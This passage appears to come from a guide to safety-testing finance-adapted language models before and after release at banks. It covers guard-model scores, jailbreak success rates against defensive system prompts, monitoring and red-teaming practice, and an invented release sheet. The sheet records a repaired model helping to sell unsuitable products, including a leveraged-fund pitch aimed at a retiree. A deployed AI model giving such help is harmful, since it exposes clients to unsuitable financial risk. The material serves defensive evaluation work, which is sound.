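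Dou and colleagues also adapted FinGuard to ten policy documents it had not seen, and its F1 score rose from 68.42 to 93.62. The test contained 100 violations and no harmless requests, so these scores mean that FinGuard caught 52 violations before the adaptation and 88 after it. A guard that flagged every request would have had an F1 score of 100.

The financial training did not make FinGuard worse at detecting general harm. Across eight general benchmarks, its average F1 was 81.00 for requests and 82.37 for answers, compared with 79.18 and 79.60 for Qwen3-8B. Results against dedicated guards were mixed, although the paper says that those guards do better. Qwen3Guard scored higher on both, at 86.78 and 85.91 in its strict setting. PolyGuard was better on requests and worse on answers, while LlamaGuard 3 and NemoGuard were worse on both. A bank could run FinGuard together with a strong general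 guard, but this would produce more false alarms.

FinGuard covers only Chinese text and Chinese rules as they stood when the team collected the documents. The team also did not test it against general jailbreak attacks. A bank outside China would therefore do better to copy the method than to install FinGuard itself.

A system prompt that forbids financial misconduct is a much weaker safeguard. Hou and colleagues tested one, also called Fin-Guard, that lists all 14 of their categories. On Chinese requests about crimes, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 81.7% to 47.7% on Qwen2.5, but only from 90.1% to 72.2% on GLM-4. Neither this prompt nor two other defensive prompts stopped FlipAttack.

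### Monitoring and supervision after release

A bank should log each request and answer, subject to its privacy rules, along with the versions of the model, system prompt, document collection and guard. Reviewers need to read a random sample of conversations that the guard did not flag, because its alerts don't reveal the violations it misses. If they find 2 violations in 500 unflagged conversations, the measured rate is 0.4%, which would mean about 40 missed violations a day if there were 10,000 unflagged conversations a day.

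The bank should repeat the release tests whenever it changes any of these components, and add new requests based on the failures it finds. It can get more test requests from automated red-teaming, in which software searches for attacks that work. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) studies such methods for financial firms. The bank should keep some test requests out of all training data, because a later model may otherwise learn to refuse those requests and little else.

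Financial supervisors have long expected banks to validate a model again after a material change. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out this expectation in their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, and also called for reviewers who are independent of the developers. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out similar principles in SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank has to confirm which version is in force and whether it covers language models. New fine-tuning or a merge should count as a material change, because either can change how a model responds to requests for help with fraud.

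### A filled-in release sheet

Suppose a bank fine-tunes an aligned 8-billion-parameter model and repairs it by interpolation. It wants to use the model for its analysts and for the staff who advise clients. Before testing, it decides that no more than 3% of answers to harmful financial requests may be harmful overall, and no more than 5% in any category. All the figures in this sheet are invented:

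| Test | Pretrained | Aligned | Finance-adapted | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill: headline sentiment (500 questions) | 62% | 74% | 88% | 87% |
| Skill: calculations from reports (300) | 41% | 61% | 74% | 70% |
| Skill: product rules (200) | 38% | 55% | 81% | 79% |
| General safety: harmful answers (300) | 180 | 3 | 21 | 4 |
| Finance-specific safety: harmful answers (400) | 260 (65%) | 10 (2.5%) | 46 (11.5%) | 10 (2.5%) |
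| – fraud and money laundering (240) | 156 | 5 | 22 | 1 |
| – market abuse and tax evasion (120) | 80 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| – selling unsuitable products (40) | 24 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| False refusals: questions from compliance staff (200) | 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Calibration: accuracy above the confidence cut-off | 61% | 84% | 76% | 85% |
| Abstention: named the missing fact (100 incomplete questions) | 4 | 41 | 12 | 33 |

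The repaired model looks ready for release. It keeps most of the financial skill, meets the bank's 80% accuracy requirement above the cut-off, and gives harmful answers to 2.5% of the financial requests, the same rate as the aligned model.

But 8 of the repaired model's 10 harmful answers helped sell clients unsuitable products. It helped with 20% of these requests, four times the bank's limit, with a 95% range of about 10% to 35%. One answer was a sales pitch for a leveraged fund, aimed at a retired client who would need her savings within a year. The total doesn't show this failure because the other 90% of the prompts cover fraud, laundering, market abuse and tax evasion, where the repaired model did better than the aligned one.

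The repaired model failed on eight prompts in this category, including the two that the aligned model failed on, so results got worse on six prompts and better on none. A split that uneven would occur about 3% of the time by chance. The bank repeated the training and repair with two more seeds, which gave 7 and 9 failures in the same category, so the problem does not come from one unlucky run.

The bank writes "not approved for client advice" on the sheet. It approves the model for analysts who sort headlines and summarise reports, with a guard checking both requests and answers. Before the bank reconsiders the model for advisers, compliance staff will write training examples in which the model declines to write such a pitch and suggests checking the client's needs first. The bank will then test the new version on 200 new requests of this kind, because the developers have already seen the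 original 40.
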